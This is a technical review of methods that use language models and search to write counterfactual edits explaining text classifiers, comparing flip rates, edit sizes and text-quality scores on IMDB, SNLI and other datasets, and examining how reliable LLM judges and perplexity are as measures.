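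In classifier-guided validation, the model writes 5 versions of each film review or 10 versions of each SNLI pair, and the classifier labels them all. If $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_n$ are the candidates, the method returns

$$x'=\arg\min_{\hat{x}_i:\,f(\hat{x}_i)=y'}d(\hat{x}_i,x)$$

which is the candidate with the target label that changes the fewest tokens. If no candidate gets the target label, it returns the one closest to the original. Validation needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works when the weights are secret, whereas ranking words by gradient does not.

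| | IMDB: flip rate | IMDB: tokens changed | SNLI: flip rate | SNLI: tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one-shot | 0.93 | 46.2 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| with important words | 0.94 | 45.4 | 0.40 | 4.4 |
| with validation | 0.99 | 34.6 | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| with both | 1.00 | 32.7 | 0.73 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, one-shot | 0.78 | 81.9 | 0.41 | 5.2 |
| with important words | 0.86 | 90.6 | 0.40 | 6.4 |
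| with validation | 0.94 | 65.5 | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| with both | 0.97 | 64.0 | 0.65 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one-shot | 0.94 | 47.5 | 0.50 | 3.7 |
| with important words | 0.97 | 43.9 | 0.44 | 3.8 |
| with validation | 0.99 | 34.5 | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| with both | 0.99 | 36.6 | 0.63 | 3.1 |

On SNLI, validation raised Llama 3.1's flip rate from 0.45 to 0.84, almost the same as MICE's 0.85. Providing the important words without validation lowered the rate from 0.45 to 0.40, and combining them with validation gave a rate 11 points lower than validation alone. The other two models show the same pattern. On IMDB there was less room for improvement, and the words helped a little, mostly with Llama 2.

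Validation also made the edits smaller, because it picks the successful candidate closest to the original text. Llama 3.1's average edit distance on IMDB fell to 34.6 tokens, below MICE's 38.5. The SNLI distances may be too low, since the average apparently includes failed pairs, for which the method returns whichever candidate changed least.

Text quality fell only slightly. With Llama 3.1 on IMDB, validation lowered the marks GPT-3.5 gave for grammar, cohesion and fluency by about 0.1 each, and supplying the important words lowered them by 0.2 to 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that having to change particular words makes the text less natural. The validated reviews still scored about a quarter of a point higher than MICE's. On SNLI, neither addition changed any of Llama 3.1's marks by more than 0.1.

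More worked examples in the prompt had mixed effects. With ten examples and validation, Llama 3.1 reached 0.87 on SNLI, slightly above MICE, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.75 to 0.70.

### Why the important words didn't help on sentence pairs

The models mostly followed the instruction. On SNLI, the share of listed words that they changed rose from 0–40% to 70–75%. But a word counts as changed if it is missing from the new text, even if the model only deleted it or replaced it with a synonym. In one pair, Llama 2 changed "A young man standing outside a laundromat" to "A young man stands outside a laundromat", which still entails the hypothesis, "A man is standing".

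The list may also contain the wrong words. In one of the printed prompts, a bearded man is talking on a cellphone next to someone lying in the street. The hypothesis is that one man is lying in the street while another stands next to him, and the model has to change the label from entailment to neutral. The listed words are "cellphone", "lying", "beard" and "talking", in order of importance. Only "lying" is relevant to the hypothesis. A model could replace the cellphone with a radio and the beard with a hat without affecting the label.

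Even an accurate list of the words behind the present label leaves out half of what the editor needs to know. Suppose a classifier adds up a score $s$ for each word, like the toy classifiers in the first section. Replacing the word $w$ with $v$ changes the total by

$$s(v)-s(w)$$

The list gives information about $s(w)$, but the effect of the edit also depends on the new word. Sometimes no existing word needs to change. If the premise is "A man is waiting for a bus" and the hypothesis is "A tall man is waiting for a bus", the label is neutral. Inserting "tall" into the premise produces entailment, while replacing "man", "waiting" or "bus" makes entailment less likely.

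Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with SHAP, which estimates a word's contribution by comparing the classifier's output with and without it in many combinations of the other words. They describe the results as similar to those with gradients, which holds on IMDB, but the flip rates with important words were 11 or 12 points lower on SNLI.

McAleese and Keane suggested that prompted models do badly on sentence pairs because they cannot identify which words matter to the classifier. If that were the main problem, a list of those words should have helped. MICE gets good results from a gradient ranking of words, but it adjusts how many of the top-ranked words it masks, and its editor has been trained to fill masked gaps with text that fits a given label.

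### Why ten attempts don't flip every label

If Llama 3.1 flipped each SNLI pair with probability 0.45 on every attempt, independently of the others, the share flipped after ten attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.45)^{10}\approx 0.997$$

The observed share was 0.84, so the attempts are far from independent, most likely because some pairs are much harder than others.

A simple model with two groups fits both figures. Suppose that a share $h$ of the pairs never flips and that each attempt on the others succeeds with probability $q$. Then

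$$(1-h)\,q=0.45\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-h)\big(1-(1-q)^{10}\big)=0.84$$

The solution is $h\approx0.16$ and $q\approx0.54$. Under this model, five attempts would flip 82% of the pairs, and attempts beyond ten would add almost nothing. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' remark that using more candidates made little difference in preliminary tests.

Some of the hard pairs might flip with a much larger sample, since a pair that flips once in 50 attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row 82% of the time. The calculation is also approximate because the flip rate of 0.45 includes changes to the wrong label, while validation requires the target label.

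GPT-4o-mini started with a higher flip rate than Llama 3.1 but gained less from validation, ending at 0.75. This may be because its ten versions of a pair were more alike. The important words may also have made versions more alike, since these words direct every attempt to the same places.

Other pairs may be hard because of the classifier, which changed its prediction for only 75% of the SNLI pairs that crowd workers had rewritten to change the true label. If its prediction doesn't change after one sensible edit, it may well not change after nine similar ones.

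Validation does not remove the information limit described for FLARE, because the classifier only chooses among candidates that the language model writes using its own assumptions about suitable edits. For the review "Bad film, 3/10", validation would select "Bad film, 8/10" over "Great film, 8/10" because it changes fewer words, but only if the model wrote both. The flip rate also fell on a classifier trained with reversed labels, where those assumptions are wrong.

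### Retrying with feedback

In validation, the model drafts each candidate independently. In *iFlip*, Wang and colleagues instead show the model its failed edit and ask it to revise, stopping as soon as the classifier gives the target label. They tried several kinds of feedback, including a list of important words and the classifier's confidence in its label.

They also tested what the feedback contributes by removing it or replacing it with arbitrary words. The table gives flip rates for OLMo 2 7B and a BERT classifier. The rows for least and most important words are averages over four ways of ranking words.

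| | IMDB | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (FIZLE) | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Retries, no feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Retries, random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Retries, least important words | 97.2% | 75.7% | 58.1% | 76.5% |
| Retries, most important words | 97.3% | 76.8% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| Retries, classifier's confidence | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |

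Most of the improvement came from retrying until the classifier's label changed. Giving the model the most important words worked about one point better than giving it the least important ones, and Wang and colleagues report that it also led to smaller edits. But random words worked better than either on average. Any list of words may lead the model to try something different, whether or not the classifier relies on those words.

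Retrying is less effective without the classifier. Wang and colleagues also tested Causal What-Ifs, a method in which the model reviews and revises its own edits without using the classifier. With OLMo 2, it flipped 40.0% of the AG News labels and 48.7% of the SNLI labels when editing the hypothesis, far below the rates for retries without feedback. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but Causal What-Ifs also keeps revising after an edit has succeeded, which can undo the flip.

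*iFlip* reran Nguyen's prompt that includes important words. With all three language models, this prompt flipped more AG News labels than FIZLE's single prompt. On SNLI it flipped fewer, whichever sentence the model edited, which agrees with Nguyen's finding that the words don't help on sentence pairs. The gain on AG News is harder to interpret because Nguyen's prompt also contains worked examples and FIZLE's does not.

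### Search, fine-tuning and unequal budgets

Ablations by Ross and colleagues suggested that MICE's high flip rate comes mostly from its search, not from fine-tuning, at least on film reviews. There is similar evidence for prompted models, since Llama 3.1 with validation nearly matched MICE on SNLI without training on the task.

The comparison with MICE is still uneven because a full MICE search generates 420 candidates, while validation uses 10 on SNLI and 5 on IMDB. However, MICE often stops before its last round.

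However, fewer candidates don't necessarily mean less computation, because the models differ in size. MICE's editor, the base version of T5, has about 220 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. Nguyen and colleagues report that a benchmark run took about two hours per dataset on an A100 graphics processor. For 488 reviews, that is about 15 seconds per review, the same as Ross and colleagues report for MICE, presumably on different hardware.

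No published comparison of MICE with a prompted model appears to give both the same budget. Gilo and Markovitch (2022), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, at least report one. Their method, TCE-Search, edits one word at a time and uses small language models to propose replacements and reject implausible texts. It decides which text to edit next by choosing the one with the lowest

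$$(1-w)\,d(x,t)+w\,h(t)$$

where $d(x,t)$ is the distance from the original and $h(t)$ measures how far the text $t$ is from getting the target label. The search begins with $w=1$, so it initially pursues only the flip. It then halves $w$ in each round, which gives more and more weight to keeping the edit small.

Gilo and Markovitch allowed TCE-Search 2,000 calls to language models per text and estimated that MICE needs about 1,080 calls. This estimate seems too high. They treat MICE's first round as being as large as the later ones, and they apparently add the classifier's predictions to the editor's outputs, while the TCE-Search budget covers only language models. Counted the same way as TCE-Search, MICE would need at most 420 calls.

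Even with the larger budget, TCE-Search did not always make smaller edits than MICE. It changed 56% of the words in Yelp reviews, compared with 27% for MICE, but 21% in sentences from film reviews, compared with 26% for MICE. In a separate test, the size of its edits fell as the budget grew, then levelled off. Comparing methods at only one budget each may therefore favour whichever gets more computation.

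*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) deals with this problem for highlights by limiting every method to the same number of forward and backward passes through the classifier, typically 1,000 per explanation. For counterfactuals, one could plot each method's flip rate against the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues do this for versions of *iFlip* using flip@k, the share of texts for which at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeded. Such curves for MICE and Llama 3.1 would show how each performs with ten candidates and with 420, though one would also have to account for the difference in model size.

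### FitCF: checking the worked examples

FitCF uses the classifier to check the worked examples in the prompt, whereas validation uses it to check every finished edit. Wang and colleagues group the texts of a dataset by meaning and select typical ones from each group. A language model edits these texts using the words that are important to a fine-tuned BERT classifier's prediction, and BERT then labels the results. Edits that flip BERT's label become worked examples for new texts, 10 on AG News and 8 on SST2. The final prompt also lists the important words of the text to be edited.

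With Qwen2.5 72B, FIZLE flipped only 21.5% of the AG News labels. Giving the model important words but no examples flipped between 16.7% and 25.0%, depending on how Wang and colleagues ranked the words, and FitCF flipped between 39.0% and 77.0%. The FitCF version that reached 77.0% made edits about three times as large as those of the other versions.

Halving the number of examples reduced the four AG News scores to between 13.5% and 18.0%. Leaving out the important words or BERT's check of the examples had a large effect only on the version that had scored 77.0%, while the other three lost between 1.5 and 5 points. The examples therefore contributed most, and they would have been nearly as useful without BERT.

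None of these scores measures how often FitCF flips BERT's label. Wang and colleagues took the important words from BERT but measured the flip rate with the same language model that wrote the edits. They note in *Truth or Twist?* that using one model to write and judge counterfactuals has become more common because large language models now classify text about as accurately as fine-tuned classifiers. But to explain BERT, one would have to run BERT on the finished edits.

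### LIME-LLM: using the failed edits as well

Validation returns one candidate and discards the rest, but the failed candidates also contain information about the classifier. If the classifier still labels "Great film, 3/10" negative but labels "Bad film, 8/10" positive, the two results together suggest that the rating matters more than the adjective.

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of information to produce highlights. The older method, LIME, deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The deletions often leave broken sentences such as "movie bad". LIME-LLM has a language model fill the gaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments. The model writes 20 versions of each text, half meant to keep the label and half meant to change it, without changing the words outside the gaps.

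For version $x_i$, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if word $j$ was kept and 0 if it was replaced. The method chooses the word weights $w$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20}\pi(x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-w\cdot z_i\big)^2$$

plus a term that limits the size of the weights. Here $f(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a label, and $\pi(x_i)$ gives more influence to versions close to the original. The result is a weight for each word, not a counterfactual, although some of the 20 versions may be counterfactuals too. With enough variation in the edits, such weights could separate the two toy classifiers, because changing the rating affects only one of them.

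Mihaila and colleagues compared the weights with the words that people had marked as reasons for the label, on 50 texts from each of three datasets. Their main score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

| | SST-2 | HateXplain (hate speech) | CoLA (grammar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
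| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM had the highest score on all three datasets, even above Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's weights. Its reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are less impressive than they sound, because LIME did worse than random ranking on two of the datasets. The scores also depend on agreement with human annotators. If a classifier relied on the rating but the annotators had marked the adjectives, a method that correctly gave the rating the largest weight would get a low score.

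## How reliable the flip and text-quality scores are

In the comparisons of MICE with FLARE, most of the evidence on text quality came from language models, through GPT-3.5 scores and GPT-2 perplexities. Measuring the flip rate also requires a way to label each counterfactual. If the label comes from the classifier being explained, it is correct by definition, but some researchers use a different model or ask people.

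### What GPT-3.5's marks measure

In CEval, GPT-3.5's scores for grammar, cohesion and fluency don't depend on whether the edit flipped the label. Random variation has little effect on the scores. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, GPT-3.5's average scores on film reviews each changed by at most 0.04.

Changing the judge changes the marks a lot but the ranking very little. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave MICE's reviews an average of 4.55 for grammar, where GPT-3.5 gave 2.71. A mark of 2.7 therefore doesn't mean the grammar is poor, and only marks from the same judge are comparable. The two models ranked the methods and human editors almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 1.0. Their marks on individual texts correlated only at 0.4 to 0.7, so a single mark is weak evidence about an edit, though an average over hundreds of texts can still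 rank methods.

Agreement between two language models doesn't show that either model's scores are right, because they may share a bias. Both scored Llama 2's reviews higher than the ones people edited. Either Llama 2 writes better than the human editors, or both judges overrate text written by language models. CEval has no human scores that could settle this.

As Nguyen and colleagues expected, Mistral gives higher scores to SNLI pairs labelled entailment than to contradictions. This held for every method and for the human edits, especially in cohesion and fluency. The difference is reasonable, because two sentences that conflict are less coherent together, but it makes the scores harder to use. A method that turns more pairs into contradictions will get lower cohesion scores even if its text is just as well written.

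Perplexity measures only how predictable each word is from the words before it. Across CEval's six sets of film reviews, the rank correlation between low perplexity and high average marks is 0.37. It rises to 0.90 without CREST, which had the second-lowest perplexity but the lowest marks.

### Perplexity and human readers

*Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification* (Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem, 2025) compares perplexity with human ratings, using sentences from the US central bank's speeches, minutes and press conferences. A RoBERTa classifier labels each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral.

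They tested the editors Polyjuice, PPLM and RELITC. PPLM steers a language model towards the target label by altering its internal representations as it generates text. RELITC is the closest to MICE, because it masks the words that matter most to the classifier's prediction and has a language model fill the gaps. Each editor generated up to five versions of a sentence, and the classifier selected the one that best fitted the target label.

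Native English speakers recruited online rated the fluency of the edits that three editors made to 100 sentences. Each edit received five ratings, for a total of 1,500. Central bank employees then rated the edits to five of the sentences for fluency and plausibility.

| | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity | Fluency, lay raters | Fluency, experts | Plausibility, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
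| PPLM | 0.51 | 0.69 | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 0.34 | 0.31 | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 0.74 | 0.14 | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the three editors in the opposite order to the human fluency ratings. PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst ratings from both groups of raters. Across individual texts, the correlation between perplexity and lay fluency ratings was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero.

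PPLM has an obvious advantage on this measure, because GPT-2 both helps to write its text and computes the perplexity. But Dobiczek and colleagues found no major differences when they computed perplexity with other models. PPLM's unfinished sentences, which were the experts' main complaint, may also help explain its scores. PPLM stops at a fixed number of tokens, and perplexity is an average over the tokens that are there, so a missing ending doesn't raise it.

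Edit distance predicted the fluency ratings better than perplexity did, but only weakly (correlation −0.21 for lay raters). Smaller edits tended to be rated more fluent, presumably because they keep more of a sentence that a professional wrote. This may not hold for film reviews, which are often badly written.

None of the automatic scores predicted plausibility. The experts found RELITC the most fluent but Polyjuice the most plausible, because RELITC used financial terms incorrectly. This ranking is tentative because it is based on only five sentences. RELITC's clear lead over Polyjuice in the experts' fluency ratings is also tentative, since the two were nearly level on the full 100.

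Dobiczek and colleagues tested GPT-4o, prompted with a few sample sentences from each class, but did not test MICE or FLARE. GPT-4o had the highest success rate of all the methods they tested and made larger edits than RELITC. They consider this kind of prompting useful for writing plausible text that changes a prediction, but not for learning about the classifier.

### Judges that accept the wrong label

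Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, tested language models as judges by giving them both correct and deliberately wrong labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated how well human-edited film reviews and SNLI pairs fitted a stated label on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 counted as agreement. Half the test used correct labels. The wrong label was the opposite one for film reviews and, for SNLI, the one that was neither the original nor the target.

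| Agreement with the stated label | GPT-3.5, right label | GPT-3.5, wrong label | GPT-4, right label | GPT-4, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 22.6% | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| SNLI, edited premise | 99.4% | 94.4% | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| SNLI, edited hypothesis | 98.6% | 96.5% | 95.5% | 42.1% |

GPT-3.5 rated nearly all labels for sentence pairs as correct. If its ratings were used as a yes-or-no test on equal numbers of right and wrong labels, they would be correct 51% to 52% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4's ratings would be correct about three quarters of the time. Nearly all of its ratings for wrong SNLI labels were either 1 or 4, so it was confident even when it was wrong.

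The researchers then hid the label and had the models choose one of the three. GPT-4 chose the right label for 59.3% of the edited premises, but it had agreed with that label for 87.7% of them when the label was shown. So for at least 28% of the premises, it accepted a label it did not choose on its own. A language model used to check for flips should therefore classify the text without being shown the target label.

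This result means that GPT-3.5 is a poor judge of whether an SNLI edit worked. It doesn't directly discredit GPT-3.5's grammar scores, because those don't depend on a stated label.

### GPT-4's marks for minimality and realism

In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues had six language models edit the film reviews and compared their edits with human ones. GPT-4 scored every edit from 1 to 4 for avoiding unnecessary changes and for being realistic. A BERT-based classifier judged whether each edit flipped the label, and edit distance was divided by the number of tokens in the original review.

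| Film reviews | Flip rate | Edit distance | GPT-4: no unnecessary changes | GPT-4: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.7% | 0.14 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| Experts | 81.2% | 0.16 | 2.69 | 2.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 0.16 | 2.91 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 0.29 | 3.15 | 2.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.3% | 0.64 | 2.74 | 2.63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.5% | 1.37 | 3.05 | 2.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 1.06 | 2.84 | 2.69 |
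| Mistral 56B | 95.5% | 0.57 | 3.07 | 2.94 |

Llama 2 70B made more edits than the original reviews had tokens, and nearly ten times as many as the crowd workers made. GPT-4 still scored it higher than the crowd workers for avoiding unnecessary changes. The rank correlation between these scores and small edit distances was only 0.18 on film reviews, though it was 0.60 on SNLI. Edit distance is exact and easy to compute, so there is little reason to use a language model to score minimality.

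GPT-4 also gave its own edits the highest average marks on SNLI and on a set of hate-speech texts. To check its marks, the researchers read 14 film reviews for which GPT-4 had scored its own edit above an expert's on every criterion. They disagreed with its scores on 12. GPT-4 had changed parts of the reviews that didn't need changing, and some of its changes made no sense in context. It had also removed mentions of torture and sex, so the researchers suspect that safety training biases GPT-4 towards text without such content. Because they only chose reviews where GPT-4 had scored its own edit higher, the 12 disagreements don't show how often its marks are wrong in general.

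The study also found that models sometimes flipped an SNLI label by copying one sentence over the other. In one example, the premise describes a photographer and an assistant taking a picture of a couple, and the hypothesis is "The photographer is taking a photo of a dog". To change the label from contradiction to entailment, GPT-4 replaced the premise with a copy of the hypothesis. The new pair is grammatical and has the target label, and GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it full marks, but it is useless as an explanation. Such copies made up at most 4.3% of any model's edits.

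*Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025), a study of sentiment in low-resource settings, reports a similar result. Human raters and two versions of GPT-4 scored edits that GPT-4 had written. The human raters marked down positive-to-negative edits when the tone became too harsh or the topic drifted, but the GPT-4 judges often gave these edits high marks. Such judges may therefore penalize a prompted model's overdone rewrites less than human readers would.

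### Which model should judge a flip

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues asked which model can best tell whether an edit by FLARE or FIZLE has changed the true label, because edits used as training data need correct labels. Fifteen models judged the edits that the five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models had made to texts from AG News, SST2 and SNLI.

They sorted the judges by their relation to the model that wrote the edit:

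- The judge is the same model.
- It belongs to the same family, such as a larger Qwen model.
- It is the same size and design as the writer, but has been trained on the output of a stronger model (a distilled model).
- It is independent of the writer, either with or without fine-tuning on the dataset.

For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled the edits to 45 texts per dataset, with at least two people per edit. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55).

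Wang and colleagues counted how often each kind of judge came closest to the human flip rate and how often it was furthest away. Independent judges without fine-tuning did best, with a ratio of closest to furthest results of 2.17. The ratio was 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for independent judges with fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned judges were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.8 percentage points.

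The flip rates for FLARE depend heavily on the judge. Each range covers the five models that wrote the edits. Wang and colleagues report differences from the human rates, which they describe as the judge's rate minus the human rate. That would put some SNLI rates above 100%, so the rates in the table are calculated on the assumption that the differences are the human rate minus the judge's rate.

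| FLARE edits judged by | AG News | SST2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71–87% | 51–73% | 100% |
| Phi-4 (independent) | 31–40% | 70–89% | 62–72% |
| Mistral Large (independent) | 28–53% | 64–79% | 38–52% |
| BERT (independent, fine-tuned) | 18–31% | 65–85% | 67–70% |

Phi-4 and Mistral Large have the same relation to the writers, but their SNLI rates for the same edits differ by 10 to 34 points. Knowing a judge's relation to the writers is therefore not enough to choose one.

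The human rates are not a perfect standard either. People labelled only the edited texts, and Wang and colleagues compared these labels with the dataset's labels for the originals. If someone would have called a business story "technology" even before the edit, the disagreement still counts as a flip. This could inflate the rates on AG News, where topics overlap. The perfect score on SNLI is especially hard to believe, because it means that all 450 edits across both prompting methods changed the label, although some came from a model with only 7 billion parameters.

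### The classifier under study and its stand-ins

A counterfactual explains a classifier's decision only if it changes that classifier's output. If BERT is the classifier to be explained, people's labels for the AG News edits are therefore irrelevant, even though they may be more accurate than BERT's. FLARE changed BERT's output on roughly 18% to 31% of the articles, and the rest of its edits explain nothing about BERT, however convincing they look to a reader. The figure is rough because the study compares BERT's label for the edited article with the dataset's label instead of with BERT's label for the original.

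The possible error from using a stand-in has a simple limit. Let $f$ be the classifier under study and $g$ the stand-in. An edit can count as a flip for one and not for the other only if they disagree about the original, the edited text or both. So

$$\big|\text{FR}_f-\text{FR}_g\big|\ \leq\ P\big[f(x)\neq g(x)\big]+P\big[f(x')\neq g(x')\big]$$

If two classifiers disagree on 5% of the originals and 25% of the edits, their flip rates can differ by up to 30 points. Two accurate classifiers seldom disagree on ordinary texts, so most of the possible difference comes from the edits. They are especially likely to disagree on small edits, which tend to move a text only just past one classifier's threshold. In CREST's experiments with MICE, fewer edits counted as flips under an outside classifier when a search had kept the edits small.

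The benchmark scores for MICE and FLARE don't have this problem, because the classifier under study judged the flips.

### Running an editor on its own output

Checking whether an edit is as small as possible is harder than measuring its size, because nobody knows the smallest edit that would work. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) adapt back-translation, which checks a translation by translating it back into the original language. They run the edited text through the same editor again and use the results to measure the editor's consistency.

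The logic follows from the definition of a counterfactual. Suppose an editor turns $x$ into $x'$, and then turns $x'$ into $x''$ to restore the original label. The text $x$ already has that label, so simply undoing the edit would work. An editor that always found the smallest edit would therefore satisfy

$$d(x',x'')\ \leq\ d(x,x')$$

and any excess is a number of changes that were certainly unnecessary.

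For the toy classifier that relies mostly on ratings, an editor changes one word to turn "Bad film, 3/10" into "Bad film, 8/10". When asked to make the review negative again, the editor changes three words and writes "Poor movie, 3/10". Restoring the rating would have been enough, so at least two of the three changes were unnecessary.

This test needs no human edits and no judge of text quality, but an editor can pass it without making minimal edits. For example, an editor that alternated between "Bad film, 3/10" and "Great film, 8/10" would change two words each time and never violate the inequality, even though changing one word is enough to flip the prediction in either direction.

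### Which differences between MICE and prompted models hold up

MICE's flip rate on film reviews is 11 points higher than FLARE's 89%, a gap far too large to be chance. The classifier under study judged all 488 reviews, so the standard error of FLARE's rate is only about 1.4 points. On SNLI, the lead over one-shot prompts (85% against 41% to 50%) is also reliable, but only for that classifier and a single attempt.

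FLARE's 20% on SNLI looks even more doubtful given the results in *Truth or Twist?*. There, FLARE's flip rate on SNLI was at least about 38% for every judge and for all five models that wrote the edits. The benchmark used a different classifier from those judges, but that classifier was 90% accurate, so it is unlikely to have missed so many real changes. The true gap between MICE and FLARE is probably much smaller than 65 points.

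The evidence that prompted models write better film reviews is weaker than the marks suggest. GPT-3.5 and Mistral both rated Llama 2 above MICE, so the direction of the difference doesn't depend on one judge, but its size might. Averaged over the three marks, FLARE led MICE by 0.32 points, while Llama 2 led the crowd workers by 0.21. If the crowd workers write as well as Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 overrates FLARE's text by the same 0.21 points, FLARE's lead shrinks to about 0.11. Human ratings of MICE's and FLARE's edits to the same reviews would settle the question.

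On SNLI, MICE's lead over FLARE in cohesion may come from the labels of the edited pairs, since contradictions get lower cohesion scores however well they are written. Differences in grammar scores are more reliable because they depend less on the label. GPT-4o-mini with a one-shot prompt scored 3.90 for grammar, compared with 3.33 for MICE. MICE's higher perplexity should count for little on either dataset, because the editor most like it in the financial study also had the worst perplexity, yet people rated its sentences the most fluent.

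## Tests on classifiers with a planted flaw or reversed labels

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful only if they know which features the classifier relies on, and nobody knows this for an ordinary neural network. The test is even harder when the classifier is accurate, because a language model can usually flip its label by rewriting the text to fit a different label, whatever features the classifier relies on.

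Ross and colleagues gave a classifier a known flaw by planting a phrase in its training data, then ran MICE on it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on reversed labels, so that it contradicted common sense, and tested prompted models on it.

### The planted phrase

Ross and colleagues used RACE, a multiple-choice reading comprehension dataset. They wanted a classifier that would choose whichever answer was closest to the phrase "It is interesting to note that". They looked for training passages with a sentence that shared at least four consecutive words with the correct answer and didn't match a wrong answer better. Of 87,866 training questions, 11,188 qualified. They then put the phrase in front of the matching sentence for about 8,800 of these questions, or 10% of the training data.

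The classifier trained on this data answered 84% of the test questions correctly, the same as the original classifier, so a developer comparing only their accuracy would have no reason to suspect either.

One test passage describes a strict father whose four children all went to Peking University. Asked how many of them went there, the classifier answered "All". To change the answer to "Three", MICE inserted "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks". The classifier then answered "Three", although the edited passage still stated that all of them went to the university. Overall, 17.2% of MICE's edits contained the words "interesting to note that".

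Highlights would not have exposed the flaw here, because the original passage didn't contain the phrase. They could show it in an altered training passage, but a developer would have to examine one. MICE can insert new words, so it can reveal the flaw on test passages that don't contain the phrase.

### What the 17.2% leaves out

Ross and colleagues don't report how often the classifier used the phrase. They could have measured this by putting the phrase next to a wrong answer in each test passage and counting how often the classifier switched to that answer. Without this number, it is unclear whether 17.2% is high or low. Even if the classifier always followed the phrase, MICE's edits wouldn't all contain it, because other edits can change the answer and MICE only needs one that works.

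There is also no figure for the original classifier. MICE's editor normally trains on the same data as the classifier, and Ross and colleagues don't specify whether the editor in this test saw the altered passages. If it did, it may have learned to write the phrase next to the right answer, whichever classifier it was editing for. How much a single edit with the phrase reveals about the classifier depends on the ratio

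$$\frac{P(\text{phrase in edit}\mid\text{flawed classifier})}{P(\text{phrase in edit}\mid\text{original classifier})}$$

The numerator is 0.172. If the same editor used the phrase in 0.1% of its edits for the original classifier, the ratio would be 172, and one such edit would be strong evidence of a flaw. If it used the phrase in 10% of them, which is how often the phrase occurs in the altered training data, the ratio would be only 1.7.

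An edit that contains the phrase may still change the classifier's answer without it. In the passage about the four children, MICE also added that three of them got good marks at the university, which might have been enough to change the answer. Deleting the phrase from each edit and running the classifier again would show whether the phrase was needed.

No one appears to have run FLARE on this classifier. FLARE's prompts contain only the text and the predicted label, so the language model would produce the phrase only by chance.

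### Ratings in film reviews

The change from "7/10" to "4/10" that flipped a warm review's label was not an isolated case. Ross and colleagues noticed several edits like it and checked whether MICE changed ratings unusually often. They took the 902 IMDB edits that changed at most 5% of the words and calculated, for each token $t$,

$$\frac{\text{share of removed tokens that are }t}{\text{share of all tokens in the original reviews that are }t}$$

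They did the same for inserted tokens and left out any token that occurred fewer than ten times. These tokens had the highest ratios:

| Target label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

When the target label was negative, four of the top five removed tokens were high ratings. Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains a rating, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

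In the warm review, MICE changed only the rating and the label flipped, which is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the rating there. The table is weaker evidence about the classifier in general. Changing a rating takes one word, so a sample of small edits will contain many changed ratings. The ratios also favour rare tokens. If a token occurs ten times in the reviews and MICE removes it five times, it will rank far above a common word like "bad", even if MICE removes "bad" many more times in total. The table doesn't show what share of the classifier's decisions depends on ratings.

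Nobody planted this pattern, so there is no known answer to check it against. But a classifier could plausibly learn it, because the IMDB labels come from the reviewers' star ratings.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) shows a negative review with the line "Rating: 4/10", in which a highlighting method called HTA gave its highest score to the token "10". LIME gave its highest score to "vampire", apparently in the same review. HTA's result suggests that the rating mattered to this classifier too, although "10" also appears in positive ratings such as "9/10".

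### A classifier trained on reversed labels

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether prompted models follow the classifier or what they themselves learned in training. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the text, on IMDB reviews with the "positive" and "negative" labels swapped. It was 17% accurate on test reviews with the normal labels, so it usually labels a bad review positive and a good one negative.

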